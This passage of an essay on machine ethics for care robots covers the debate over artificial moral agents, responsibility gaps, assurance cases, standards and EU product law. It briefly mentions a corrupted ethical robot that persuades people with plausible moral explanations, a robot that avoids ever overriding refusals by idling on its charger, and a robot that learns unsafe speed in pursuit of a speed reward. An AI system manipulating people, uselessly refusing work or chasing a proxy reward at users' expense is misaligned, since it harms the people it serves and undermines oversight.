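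Agreement among judges is evidence that they are right only if they are reliable and reasonably independent. If five ethicists were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 94% of the time. But if they had all learned the same mistaken view from the same teachers, their majority would be hardly more reliable than a single ethicist. Nobody can measure how often ethicists are right, because that would require already knowing the correct answers.

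LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to ask whether a machine fits certain values, and to specify whose values they are. A robot's agreement with the residents of a care home would then be useful evidence that it suits those residents, even if it doesn't settle questions about ethics in general. Anderson and Anderson are more optimistic. They hold that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. Their results give this view some support, but the support is weakest in cases where treatment is refused.

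A machine can also match an ethicist's verdicts for bad reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. The same problem can arise in a much simpler machine. If a robot stops pressing a patient who has refused, it matches an ethicist's verdict whether it stopped because of her refusal or because its battery was low, but in the second case it would have continued with a charged battery.

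## Whether robots should make ethical decisions at all

Some critics think that no robot should make ethical decisions. A robot that stops pressing a patient because its battery is low has not made one. The critics object to "artificial moral agents", which *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) defines as robots that reason, without a person's input at the time, about moral questions beyond safety. These correspond roughly to Moor's explicit ethical agents.

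The usual argument for building robots that make ethical decisions is that robots will face situations in which their choices matter morally, designers cannot foresee all of those situations, and a robot that ignores ethics will therefore do harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will work in hospitals and armies, but deny that they therefore need moral reasoning. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have it.

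### Moral situations and moral roles

A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a resident, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this example to distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. They also cite Corti, software that analyzes emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on these alerts, but the operator decides how to respond.

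Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that a person can't always make the decision, because when a car must brake at once there is no time to consult anyone. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of replies from several machine ethicists, Fabio Fossa argues that if a task calls for moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands over that judgement too. Society can then forbid the machine, ignore the moral side of its task, or build it to handle that side. Fossa prefers the last option.

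The critics are right that giving a robot a moral role is a choice. Alan Winfield, another contributor, agrees with them that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. But a company that leaves a robot alone with the woman overnight has already made that choice, because it has left the robot to decide whether to call for help.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend limiting where people use robots that are too complex to predict. AlphaGo's designers can't predict its next move, but this is harmless because the program only plays the board game Go. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone as a humanoid dishwashing robot might. An enveloped car would need zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers.

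Formosa and Ryan answer that such zones would leave people everywhere else exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous than self-driving cars. Cars could also break down inside the zone, and people or animals could get in. Envelopment suits care robots even less well, because the person who needs care is inside the zone with the robot. Limiting the robot's tasks is more promising. A robot that only carries laundry will never have to decide what to do when someone refuses medicine, although it may still find someone on the floor.

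But unforeseen situations do not always call for ethical reasoning. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2018), Cave, Nyrup and colleagues describe an automated factory whose machines must shut down whenever a person enters. Detecting the person may be hard, but the ethical rule is simple. They think ethical reasoning becomes important under "moral complexity", when ethicists can't state a fully specific rule and the morally different situations are too varied to list in advance. Deciding when a patient's health outweighs her refusal may be such a case. Moral complexity is a better reason to give robots ethical reasoning than unforeseen situations are, but it applies to far fewer robots.

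### Where safety is not enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would prevent harm through ordinary engineering and precautions, just as lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws away from young children. They also object to calling robots "moral", because users may then believe that a robot cares about them.

Formosa and Ryan accept that safety is enough for a toaster, but they describe three situations in which it is not enough for a robot. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it also won't rescue someone who falls in. A triage robot that is short of medicine has to put one patient's safety before another's. A robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient take every dose, even though she has chosen not to.

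Some critics dismiss the ethical robots built so far as "safety plus" machines. Winfield and colleagues answer that the intention behind an act makes it ethical, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This argument is too broad, because the sensor on a lift door also embodies its designers' good intentions. Formosa and Ryan's examples are more persuasive, because in each one a robot could meet ordinary safety requirements and still treat someone badly.

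### Other reasons for building moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject four other reasons, and Formosa and Ryan answer each objection.

| Reason | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The public will trust robots more | People need reasons to trust the makers and their methods, and they can't easily trust a machine that is unpredictable | People can learn which principles a robot acts on, although a robot that deceives patients for their own good would lose trust |
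| Robots could refuse immoral orders | Misuse is hard to recognise: a car that won't start for a drunk driver could trap a woman fleeing violence | A simple breathalyser lock already traps her, and a machine that considered the context might not |
| Robots could judge better than people | This assumes a known standard of moral truth, and good judgement may need emotion | In an emergency, software may have time to weigh considerations when a person can only react |
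| Building them teaches us about morality | Human morality depends on emotion, circumstances and evolution, which ethical theories leave out | The Andersons' software found a principle in ethicists' verdicts that nobody had stated before |

The last reply supports research, which the moratorium would allow. The reply about emergencies depends heavily on crash dilemmas, which Winfield and colleagues think should not influence car design.

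Large language models have also made the moratorium harder to apply. In 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of no explicit ethical agent in real-world use, so a manufacturer could leave ethical reasoning out. But a robot that plans with such a model may make judgements about right and wrong even if nobody designed it to.

### What could go wrong

Cave and colleagues see good reasons to pursue machine ethics, but they identify four kinds of risk. The most obvious is that an ethical machine could fail or be corrupted. Its mistakes matter more than a nurse's because every copy makes them. If 10,000 robots each handle one refusal a week and misjudge one in 1,000, the same fault will affect ten patients a week. Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a corrupter would have to change very little. A corrupted robot that gave plausible moral explanations might also persuade people to accept what it did.

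Machines could also marginalise some people's values. Some philosophers hold that certain values cannot be ranked against each other. Actions then have only a partial order, meaning that for some pairs, neither action is better and the two are not equally good. A robot must still choose, so its designers need a rule for such cases, and a popular robot would apply the same rule in every home that uses it. If the designers assume that an adult patient decides alone, for instance, the robot may not suit a family that makes medical decisions together.

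A machine that reasons about ethics might also count as a moral patient, a being whose interests matter in their own right. People might then have a duty not to switch it off. Cave and colleagues thought it unlikely that the machines of 2018 could suffer, but they suggested that other sophisticated abilities might lead people to grant machines moral status. This risk seems remote for a robot that follows 39 rules about meals and falls. If a more advanced robot did raise the question of moral status, it would probably be because of its general abilities, so removing its ethical rules would not resolve the question.

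The remaining risk is that people will lose the skill or the willingness to make moral decisions. Automation can hide a person's incompetence, erode the skills of competent people, and then fail in the unusual cases where someone must take over. A nurse whose robot has handled routine refusals for five years might face only the hardest ones, with little practice. Formosa and Ryan reply that this is a problem only if people hand over much of their moral work, and that robots can advise instead of deciding. They also think it would be perverse to reject better decisions so that people can keep making worse ones. That is fair if the robot's decisions are better, but existing tests can't establish this for disputed refusals.

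### The responsibility gap

Even people who are willing to take responsibility may not deserve it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. The manual for an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

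A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement, because neither party can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible. The problem is worse with neural networks, which contain no rules that people can inspect.

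The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon committed a war crime, the programmer would not have chosen the target, the commander could not have predicted the choice, and nobody could meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

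### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that machines can be highly autonomous and still leave people responsible. It borrows the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on weapons. Putting a person beside a stop button doesn't guarantee this control, because that person may lack the time or information to use the button well. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

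The **tracking** condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to changes in the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and in the relevant facts around it. One image classifier seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to track the snow in the background rather than the animals, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The **tracing** condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who was in a position to understand what the system could do. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for deciding to drink before driving. In the same way, a designer can be responsible for an accident that happens years later.

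Tracking does not guarantee good behaviour, since a robot can respond to bad reasons. The condition also leaves open whose reasons count. If the woman's daughter wants the robot to call after every fall and the woman does not, the robot can't do what both want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) later tried to resolve an ambiguity in their account.

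### Who is responsible for a broken hip?

Suppose the woman's robot brings her meals and keeps learning to do it faster. After two months it takes the corner from the kitchen into the hall at 1.2 metres per second. One evening she steps out of the bathroom, and the robot hits her and breaks her hip.

| Person | Could they have foreseen it? | Could they have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Not this collision, but a reward for speed makes fast driving near people likely | Yes, with a speed limit that learning cannot change |
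| Manager who approved the sale | Yes, if tests had covered months of learning | Yes, by delaying the sale or disabling learning in homes |
| Daughter who set it up | Only if the manual explained that its speed could change | Perhaps, if it had a setting to stop the learning |
| Visiting nurse | Only if she noticed the change and knew it was dangerous | Perhaps, by reporting it |
| The woman | She may have noticed it getting faster | Hardly, if she depended on it for meals |

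According to Matthias, the engineer may escape responsibility because nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn. This seems too generous, since the engineer could foresee that a robot rewarded for speed might hit someone without knowing when or where. Matthias partly allows for this by noting that a manufacturer may still be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings.

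The robot also failed the tracking condition, because it responded to delivery time but not to the danger of hitting a frail woman. Whether it met the tracing condition depends on what people at the company knew. If the engineers knew that the robot's speed could rise and released it without a limit, the injury traces back to that decision. The condition may not be met if nobody understood the danger, which could happen if the engineers knew about the speed but not how frail the users were, while the care managers knew the users but thought the speed was fixed.

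In that case, meaningful human control gives a reason why the company should not have sold the robot until someone understood both facts, but the woman can't use it to determine whom to blame. The account is therefore more useful for preventing responsibility gaps than for filling them after an injury.

Some gaps will remain. If the company had set a sensible limit and tested it well, and a sensor then failed in a way nobody could have expected, there might be no one to blame. The legal question of who must pay is separate from the moral one, and society already shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. Formosa and Ryan cite a proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance scheme for users of automated vehicles, which could be adapted to care robots. They admit that insurance won't satisfy people who want to see someone punished.

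### Norms that people set and own

A middle position is that robots should follow ethical norms, but people should write those norms and take the blame for their results. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, observe that a machine's motive for behaving ethically comes from its designers, its users and regulators. All three therefore need a way to verify that it behaves ethically. The Andersons, who want robots to act on ethical principles, also blame the people who design and build a robot for its misconduct.

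This position can handle Formosa and Ryan's three situations if people write suitable rules beforehand, such as a duty to call for help, an order of priority for patients, and a rule about refusals that allows exceptions. Much of the remaining disagreement is then about how to define an artificial moral agent. Formosa and Ryan would count even a car as a simple one if its program steered it towards the smaller group of pedestrians on utilitarian grounds. A care robot with SLEEC rules might qualify too, and the moratorium could then prevent its sale even though people had chosen every rule.

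The position is weakest in situations the rules don't cover. The repaired fall rule, for example, does not cover a woman who refuses help and then loses consciousness. Designers can require the robot to contact a person whenever no rule fits, but someone must be available to answer, and the robot must first recognise that the situation matters morally. Cave and colleagues regard picking out the morally relevant features of a situation as a kind of ethical reasoning.

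Ownership of the rules can also be nominal. If a manufacturer copies a ruleset from another product and nobody at the care home has read it, people wrote the rules but nobody at the home has taken responsibility for them. A named person should be able to explain and change each rule. This position also doesn't protect nurses' skills, because a robot that follows their rules still takes over decisions they used to make.

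Even so, it seems the best choice for today's care robots. It gives the woman more than collision avoidance, and written rules are much easier to verify than open-ended moral judgement. Poulsen would allow slightly more freedom. His example, in Poulsen and colleagues, is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control when she is about to hit something. The robot can adapt to her values only within limits its designers have fixed.

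### Which methods remain useful

Most methods for building and checking ethical robots are useful whichever side is right, though for different purposes.

| View | Methods for building | Methods for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Robots should reason about ethics | Consequence engines, learned duties, constitutions | Proofs, monitors, comparison with ethicists, trials with users |
| Safety and limits on use are enough | Speed and force limits, shields, restricted tasks | Proofs, monitors, tests for dangerous failures |
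| Robots should follow norms that people own | SLEEC rules, runtime enforcement | Ruleset checks, proofs of compliance, review by the people affected |

Someone who rejects machine ethics altogether can still use a consequence engine to predict collisions. The Andersons' learning software could help people draft rules, since they can read the principle it finds and reject it before any robot uses it. Logs are valuable whatever one's position on machine ethics, because without them nobody could establish when the robot in the hall began to speed up.

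Robots that reason more freely need more supervision. Winfield and colleagues propose that a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives examine an explicitly ethical robot's rules or training cases. People, perhaps the same panel, would then review every ethical decision the robot makes during a probationary period. This would catch some bad decisions that no proof had ruled out, but only after the robot had made them, so the first trials should involve decisions that a person can still reverse.

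## Assurance cases, standards and certification

A regulator deciding whether to approve a care robot might receive a proof about its decision layer, several hundred test results and the minutes of a meeting with nurses. None of these shows on its own that the robot is acceptable. An assurance case explains how they fit together by stating a claim about the robot, breaking it into smaller claims, attaching evidence to each, and listing the assumptions behind the reasoning.

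Engineers first used assurance cases for safety. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces their adoption in Britain's offshore industry to the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Many engineers draw the cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which dates from the 1990s. The main claim is at the top, a strategy below it explains why smaller claims support it, and each branch ends in a reference to evidence. The support is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion even if all the evidence was sound.

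### A small case about refusing help

Suppose the main claim is that the robot respects the woman's refusal of help after a fall without leaving her in unacceptable danger. The stated context is that she lives alone in a single-storey flat and can make her own decisions.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests on | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The rule about refusals is acceptable | Reviews by users, relatives and clinicians, and a trial in her home | Judgement | The reviewers thought of the cases that matter |
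| 2. The decision layer follows the rule | A model-checking result | Proof | The checked program is the one in her robot |
| 3. The robot seldom mistakes silence or a groan for a refusal | 600 staged falls without such a mistake | Test | The actors sound like someone with a head injury |
| 4. A call reaches someone who can come | Test calls every month | Test | The line also works in an emergency |
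| 5. Someone reviews the case when her health or home changes | The care agency's procedures | Judgement | Staff notice the change |

The argument has five supporting claims: the rule is good, the robot decides by it, the decision uses correct information, the decision has its intended effect, and all of this stays true. If any of these fails, the main claim loses its support.

The labels in the third column are less clear-cut than they look. By the formula for trials without failures, 600 successful tests put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 0.5%. At that rate, if 2,000 women with such robots each had one fall a year that left them unable to answer, the robots could mistake up to ten of them a year for people refusing help. Tests can't determine whether ten such mistakes a year are acceptable, so somebody has to judge that.

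An assurance case can also hide a fault that engineers know how to find. The repaired fall rule from the ALMI project does not cover a woman who refuses help and then loses consciousness. Claim 2 would still hold but claim 1 would be false, and the reviews would not reveal this unless a reviewer had thought of that sequence. If claim 1 were split to include a separate statement that a refusal lapses when she stops responding, the gap would be obvious because there would be no evidence for that statement.

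### What designers cannot write down

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They identify three causes: the surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe fully, the system is itself complex and may change as it learns, and people hand over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and ethical judgement. For example, designers intend the care robot to help the woman if she needs help, but the specification refers to a detected fall, a spoken answer and a time limit.

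With machine learning, engineers can train a network on examples without writing a specification. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because the engineers must then show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they never spelled out. In their example, a network rates an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it rates the object as 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign.

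Manufacturers can narrow the gap by limiting what a system does and the conditions in which it is used. Burton and colleagues describe cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of highway, in limited weather and without overtaking. The makers of the care robot could similarly refuse to sell it to people with dementia. That would make the assumption about decision-making more likely to be true, but it would exclude some of the people who most need help after a fall.

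McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that older safety methods still apply but need additions, especially where learned components handle perception and decision-making.

### Arguing that a robot's use is ethical

Porter and colleagues extend the assurance case from safety to ethics. The main claim of their template, PRAISE, is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated context is ethically acceptable. They define this to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system, so an objection must be reasonable to defeat the claim.

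Three lines of argument come first, each of which ends in a table of who is affected and how:

- **Benefit.** The authors of the case identify who gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them. They also plan how to check that it continues.
- **Harm.** They do the same for risks, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, discrimination, lost work and damage to the environment.
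- **Autonomy.** They ask whether the system pressures or deceives people, whether it responds to the things those people consider important, and whether people can consent to it and stop it.

A fourth argument, about justice, combines the three tables and directly supports the main claim. Filled in for the woman's robot, they might look like this:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
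|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Help after a fall | Missed falls, a camera in her home | Regular checks she may not want |
| Her daughter | Less worry | False alarms at night | Little |
| Visiting friends | None | The camera records them | They can avoid it only by staying away |
| Night carers | Fewer routine visits | Lost work | Less say in how care happens |

The justice argument first rules out any distribution in which a group bears only risk, or bears risk for a minimal benefit without compensation. The friends bear only risk, so the company would have to change something, perhaps by deleting images at once unless there has been a fall. The next step is to check that the robot does not entrench existing inequalities, as it might if a council kept human night carers only in wealthier districts. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the remaining distribution,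 moving back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to be present so that the most powerful party does not dominate.

Transparency supports all four arguments. People need enough true, relevant and understandable information about both the machine and its makers' decisions. Porter and colleagues do not count transparency as a core principle because it can also do harm. For instance, a company can hide an awkward fact by releasing too much information.

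A safety case is much narrower than PRAISE. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where the hazards include collisions and, at worst, a fire or explosion. A safety case for the drone has to show that its makers have controlled these hazards. It does not have to show that miners benefit from the drone or consider who loses work because of it, so a robot with no benefits could pass if it was safe enough, though it would fail PRAISE.

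The wider claim is also harder to support. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure psychological harm, lost autonomy or non-financial benefits, and they illustrate the template with an imaginary robotaxi service, not a completed case. It is unclear what should happen if the participants never agree. I do not expect regulators to adopt the template as a pass-or-fail test soon. For now, it is more useful for making a company list people, such as the visiting friends, whom a safety engineer might never consult.

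### Keeping the argument up to date

A software update can make an assurance case out of date. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of the work of updating the case. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one.

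The engineers keep a file of the properties they want to prove. Each time they save a change to it, a plugin runs the model checker PRISM and writes a new argument from the results. The argument has one main claim and a smaller claim for each property, with the latest result attached as evidence. This should prevent the common mistake of continuing to cite a proof about an earlier version.

The process is only partly automatic. Engineers still link results from a second model checker and tag the claims that a run-time monitor should watch by hand. In the full design, new data from the robot would raise or lower confidence in a claim, and the claim would reopen for review if confidence fell below a threshold such as 0.95. Abeywickrama and colleagues have left that stage to future work.

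Automation also can't ensure that a formula means what the engineers think it means. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one of their properties as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its Caution mode. The published formula is:

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

This means that, with probability 1, radiation will at some moment be at the warning level while the robot is in Caution mode. A robot that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second would satisfy this condition. The formula G(rad = 1 → F sw = 1), which applies to every warning, is closer to the description. As published, the plugin could attach a correct result to a claim it does not support, and repeat the error with every update.

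The robot's surroundings can change too, even if nobody touches its software. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification usually assumes a finite, unchanging set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance. They propose that a robot carry a safety model, which holds the limits and assumptions from its safety case, and a self model, which describes how each of its components should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second slows to 10, the robot can alert its operator, change its plans or ignore the sensor.

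They call this dynamic self-certification, a slightly misleading name because the robot only checks whether it is still within the limits of its existing certificate and never issues itself a new one. A slow sensor is easy to notice, but Fisher, Collins and colleagues concede that a sensor delivering wrong data at the right rate is often harder to detect. The woman's robot would have even more difficulty detecting that she can no longer make her own decisions, since no component reports this. The designers must also decide what the robot should do outside its limits, because shutting down could leave her with no help.

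### Licensing robots the way people are licensed

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) use the licensing of pilots, drivers and doctors to work out what regulators should require of machines. They divide an autonomous system into three layers. The examples from care are additions to those in the paper.

| Layer | In an aircraft | In a care robot | Suitable evidence |
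|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Stopping before it touches someone | Simulation and physical tests |
| Rules | Rules of the air | Calling for help unless she refuses | Formal verification, scenario tests |
| Principles | Airmanship | Deciding what to do when no rule fits | Proofs about priorities, difficult scenarios |

The separation of the last two layers is new. The robot normally follows its rules and reasons from principles only in unusual situations, including those where it may have to break a rule. For example, an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash should tell air traffic control and enter a forbidden but unpopulated area if it would otherwise come down on a populated one.

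To find requirements for each layer, the team asks four questions about the person who does the job now: what the licensing tests cover, what examiners assume without testing, which laws apply and when the person may depart from them, and what controls and displays the person uses. The question about examiners' assumptions may be the most productive. No examiner checks whether a pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, or whether a carer will notice that someone is shivering, but a robot's makers have to specify such things. Some tests also have to change. A written exam would show little, because software can memorise the answers without being able to apply them.

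Regulators also need to specify how much work the system must do, because a system that does nothing useful can still meet its safety requirements. An air traffic control program could prevent all conflicts between aircraft by grounding them, and a care robot could avoid ever overriding a person's refusal by staying on its charger.

Applying this approach to care raises two difficulties. Some places, including England, do not license individual home carers, so regulators there would have less to copy. The principles layer also needs legal permission to break rules. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, as they understood it in 2020, did not let drivers exceed a speed limit even to save a life, and a certifier could hardly approve software for doing what the law forbids. The team also leaves open what counts as a good decision, so the framework organises the evidence about ethical behaviour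 but does not supply the standard for judging it.

### What the standards require

Most standards for robots address injury and give little guidance on autonomy. The British guide BS 8611, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, was an early exception. Luckcuck explains that it extends the engineer's idea of a hazard to ethical hazards, which are possible sources of harm to psychological, social or environmental well-being. For example, a robot that never touched its user would still present an ethical hazard if it made her anxious by checking on her every two hours or led her to believe it was fond of her.

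Luckcuck thinks that designers should remove such hazards before use, and that leaving them to emerge in use is by definition unethical. That seems too strict, since some hazards, such as a growing dislike of the checks, may appear only in use. It would be fairer to blame designers who did not look for hazards or had no plan for any they might find later.

The other main standards cover different parts of the problem:

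| Standard | Edition | What it asks for | What conformity leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | 2023 | Guidance on finding and reducing ethical hazards | Whether the robot passes, since a guide sets no requirements to certify against |
| IEEE 7000 | 2021 | A design process that collects people's values, ranks them and turns them into requirements | Whether the ranking was right |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | Measurable levels of transparency for groups such as users and accident investigators | Whether the decisions it makes visible are good |
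| IEEE 7009 | 2024 | Methods for designing systems that fail safely | Whether the safe state is right for the person present |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 | Safe design, protective measures and user information for personal care robots | Most questions of consent and privacy |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | A safety case for a driverless vehicle | How much risk is acceptable, and to whom |

A care robot could conform to everything in this table that applies to it and still treat its user badly. Suppose its makers followed IEEE 7000 carefully, but the relatives in the group outvoted the residents and ranked safety above respect for refusals. The robot would then call an ambulance over the woman's objections, even though the process conformed to the standard. Conformity with IEEE 7001 might help her find out why, but it wouldn't make the decision right.

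Standards of this kind are still worth having. A regulator can check whether a company looked for ethical hazards much more easily than whether its robot is ethical, and a company that never looked is unlikely to have dealt with them. But Fisher, Collins and colleagues stress that even a safety certificate does not guarantee that a system is safe, and means only that the law treats the remaining risk as acceptable.

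### European product law

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is one of the two European Union laws that matter most for a care robot. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. It covers physical safety and requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

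The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of these were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027, but an amending law of 8 July 2026 postponed both dates. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

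One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The amendment also removed machinery, including robots, from the full high-risk regime of the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means a care robot sold as machinery in the spring of 2027 will have to meet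 the new machinery rules and not yet the added AI requirements.

Another change, which could matter more for ethics, is the narrower definition of a "safety component" in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The definition helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now qualifies only if its intended purpose, as its provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used only for assistance, convenience or efficiency does not qualify. A fall detector that calls for help probably does. Software that decides when to open the curtains, or how often to repeat a reminder, may well not, although privacy and autonomy are most often at stake in these decisions.

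Even meeting all the requirements would not establish that a robot behaves ethically. A manufacturer must consider risks to fundamental rights and let people oversee the system, but the requirements do not specify how long a refusal should hold.

### Investigating accidents

Some faults will get past every check, so investigators need a way to find out what happened. In 2017 Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Luckcuck describes it as a record of the robot's sensor input and internal state that investigators can use to check the robot's decisions after a failure.

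Consider again the robot that mistakes the groan of an unresponsive woman for the word "no". Its record might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Fall detected, score 0.8 |
| 14:02:12 | Robot asks whether to call for help |
| 14:02:15 | Speech recogniser returns "no", confidence 0.55 |
| 14:02:15 | Exception for refusals applies; no call |

Investigators could see that the decision layer had followed its rule and that the recogniser's output had been uncertain. They could not tell that she had groaned unless the recorder had also kept the sound. The obstacle to keeping sound is privacy, since the recorder would hold everything said in her home. Storage is not a problem, because a full day of speech-quality audio takes up less than 3 gigabytes.

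When the woman fainted behind the sofa, the robot detected nothing. A recorder designed to overwrite its data every half-hour unless the robot detects an incident would therefore have erased the evidence before anyone found her. A recorder that kept two days of encrypted data, with the key held by an independent investigator, would be more useful and perhaps no more intrusive.

Winfield and Jirotka's RoboTIPS project developed the recorder along with a method of investigation, using staged accidents in which volunteers play the victims, witnesses and investigators. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an older woman collapsed on the floor while her robot, which should have called for help, wanders aimlessly. The investigators must combine the robot's data with what the witnesses remember.

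In a staged accident, unlike a real one, the organisers know what happened and can check whether the investigators got it right. However, staging cannot reproduce the pressure on a company that expects a lawsuit. After the 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise was not open with regulators about how its car had dragged the pedestrian. A record outside the company's control would have made that harder to conceal. Automated car accidents also come under experienced investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, whereas the manufacturer's complaints department may be the only body that looks into an accident with a care robot at home.

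### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias. The people who write them set out to argue that a system is safe, and they tend to find the support they look for.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had missed the danger. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years.

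Ethics assurance cases may be even more vulnerable. A fire can eventually reveal that a claim about a fuel pipe was wrong, but a wrong claim that residents accept a robot's checks may never be detected if the residents who dislike them are too polite or too confused to complain.

One remedy is to record doubts in the case itself. (The literature calls these "defeaters", which is also its term for exceptions to SLEEC rules.) For claim 3 in the care robot's case, the doubts might be that the actors do not sound injured, that nobody tested the robot with the television on, and that the recogniser has changed since the trials. The team writing the case must answer each doubt or leave it visible to the regulator. This gives the team a reason to look for problems, but the method depends on their honesty and imagination, and they will look better if they list three doubts and answer them all than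 if they list ten and answer eight.

Other proposals quantify confidence. If the five claims in the care robot's case are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to use more elaborate methods to update such figures as a robot works. But the inputs are often opinions, and two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, showed in 2017 that published methods of this kind can give implausible results.

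Independent review is probably the best of the remedies, provided that the reviewers don't depend on the manufacturer for their next contract. Work on SLEEC rules supports this indirectly, since a tool found dozens of faults that the people who wrote the rules had missed. However, there is little direct evidence of how well reviewers find faults in assurance cases. Researchers could collect some by planting known faults, such as the missing rule for a woman who refuses help and then passes out, and counting how many reviewers notice.
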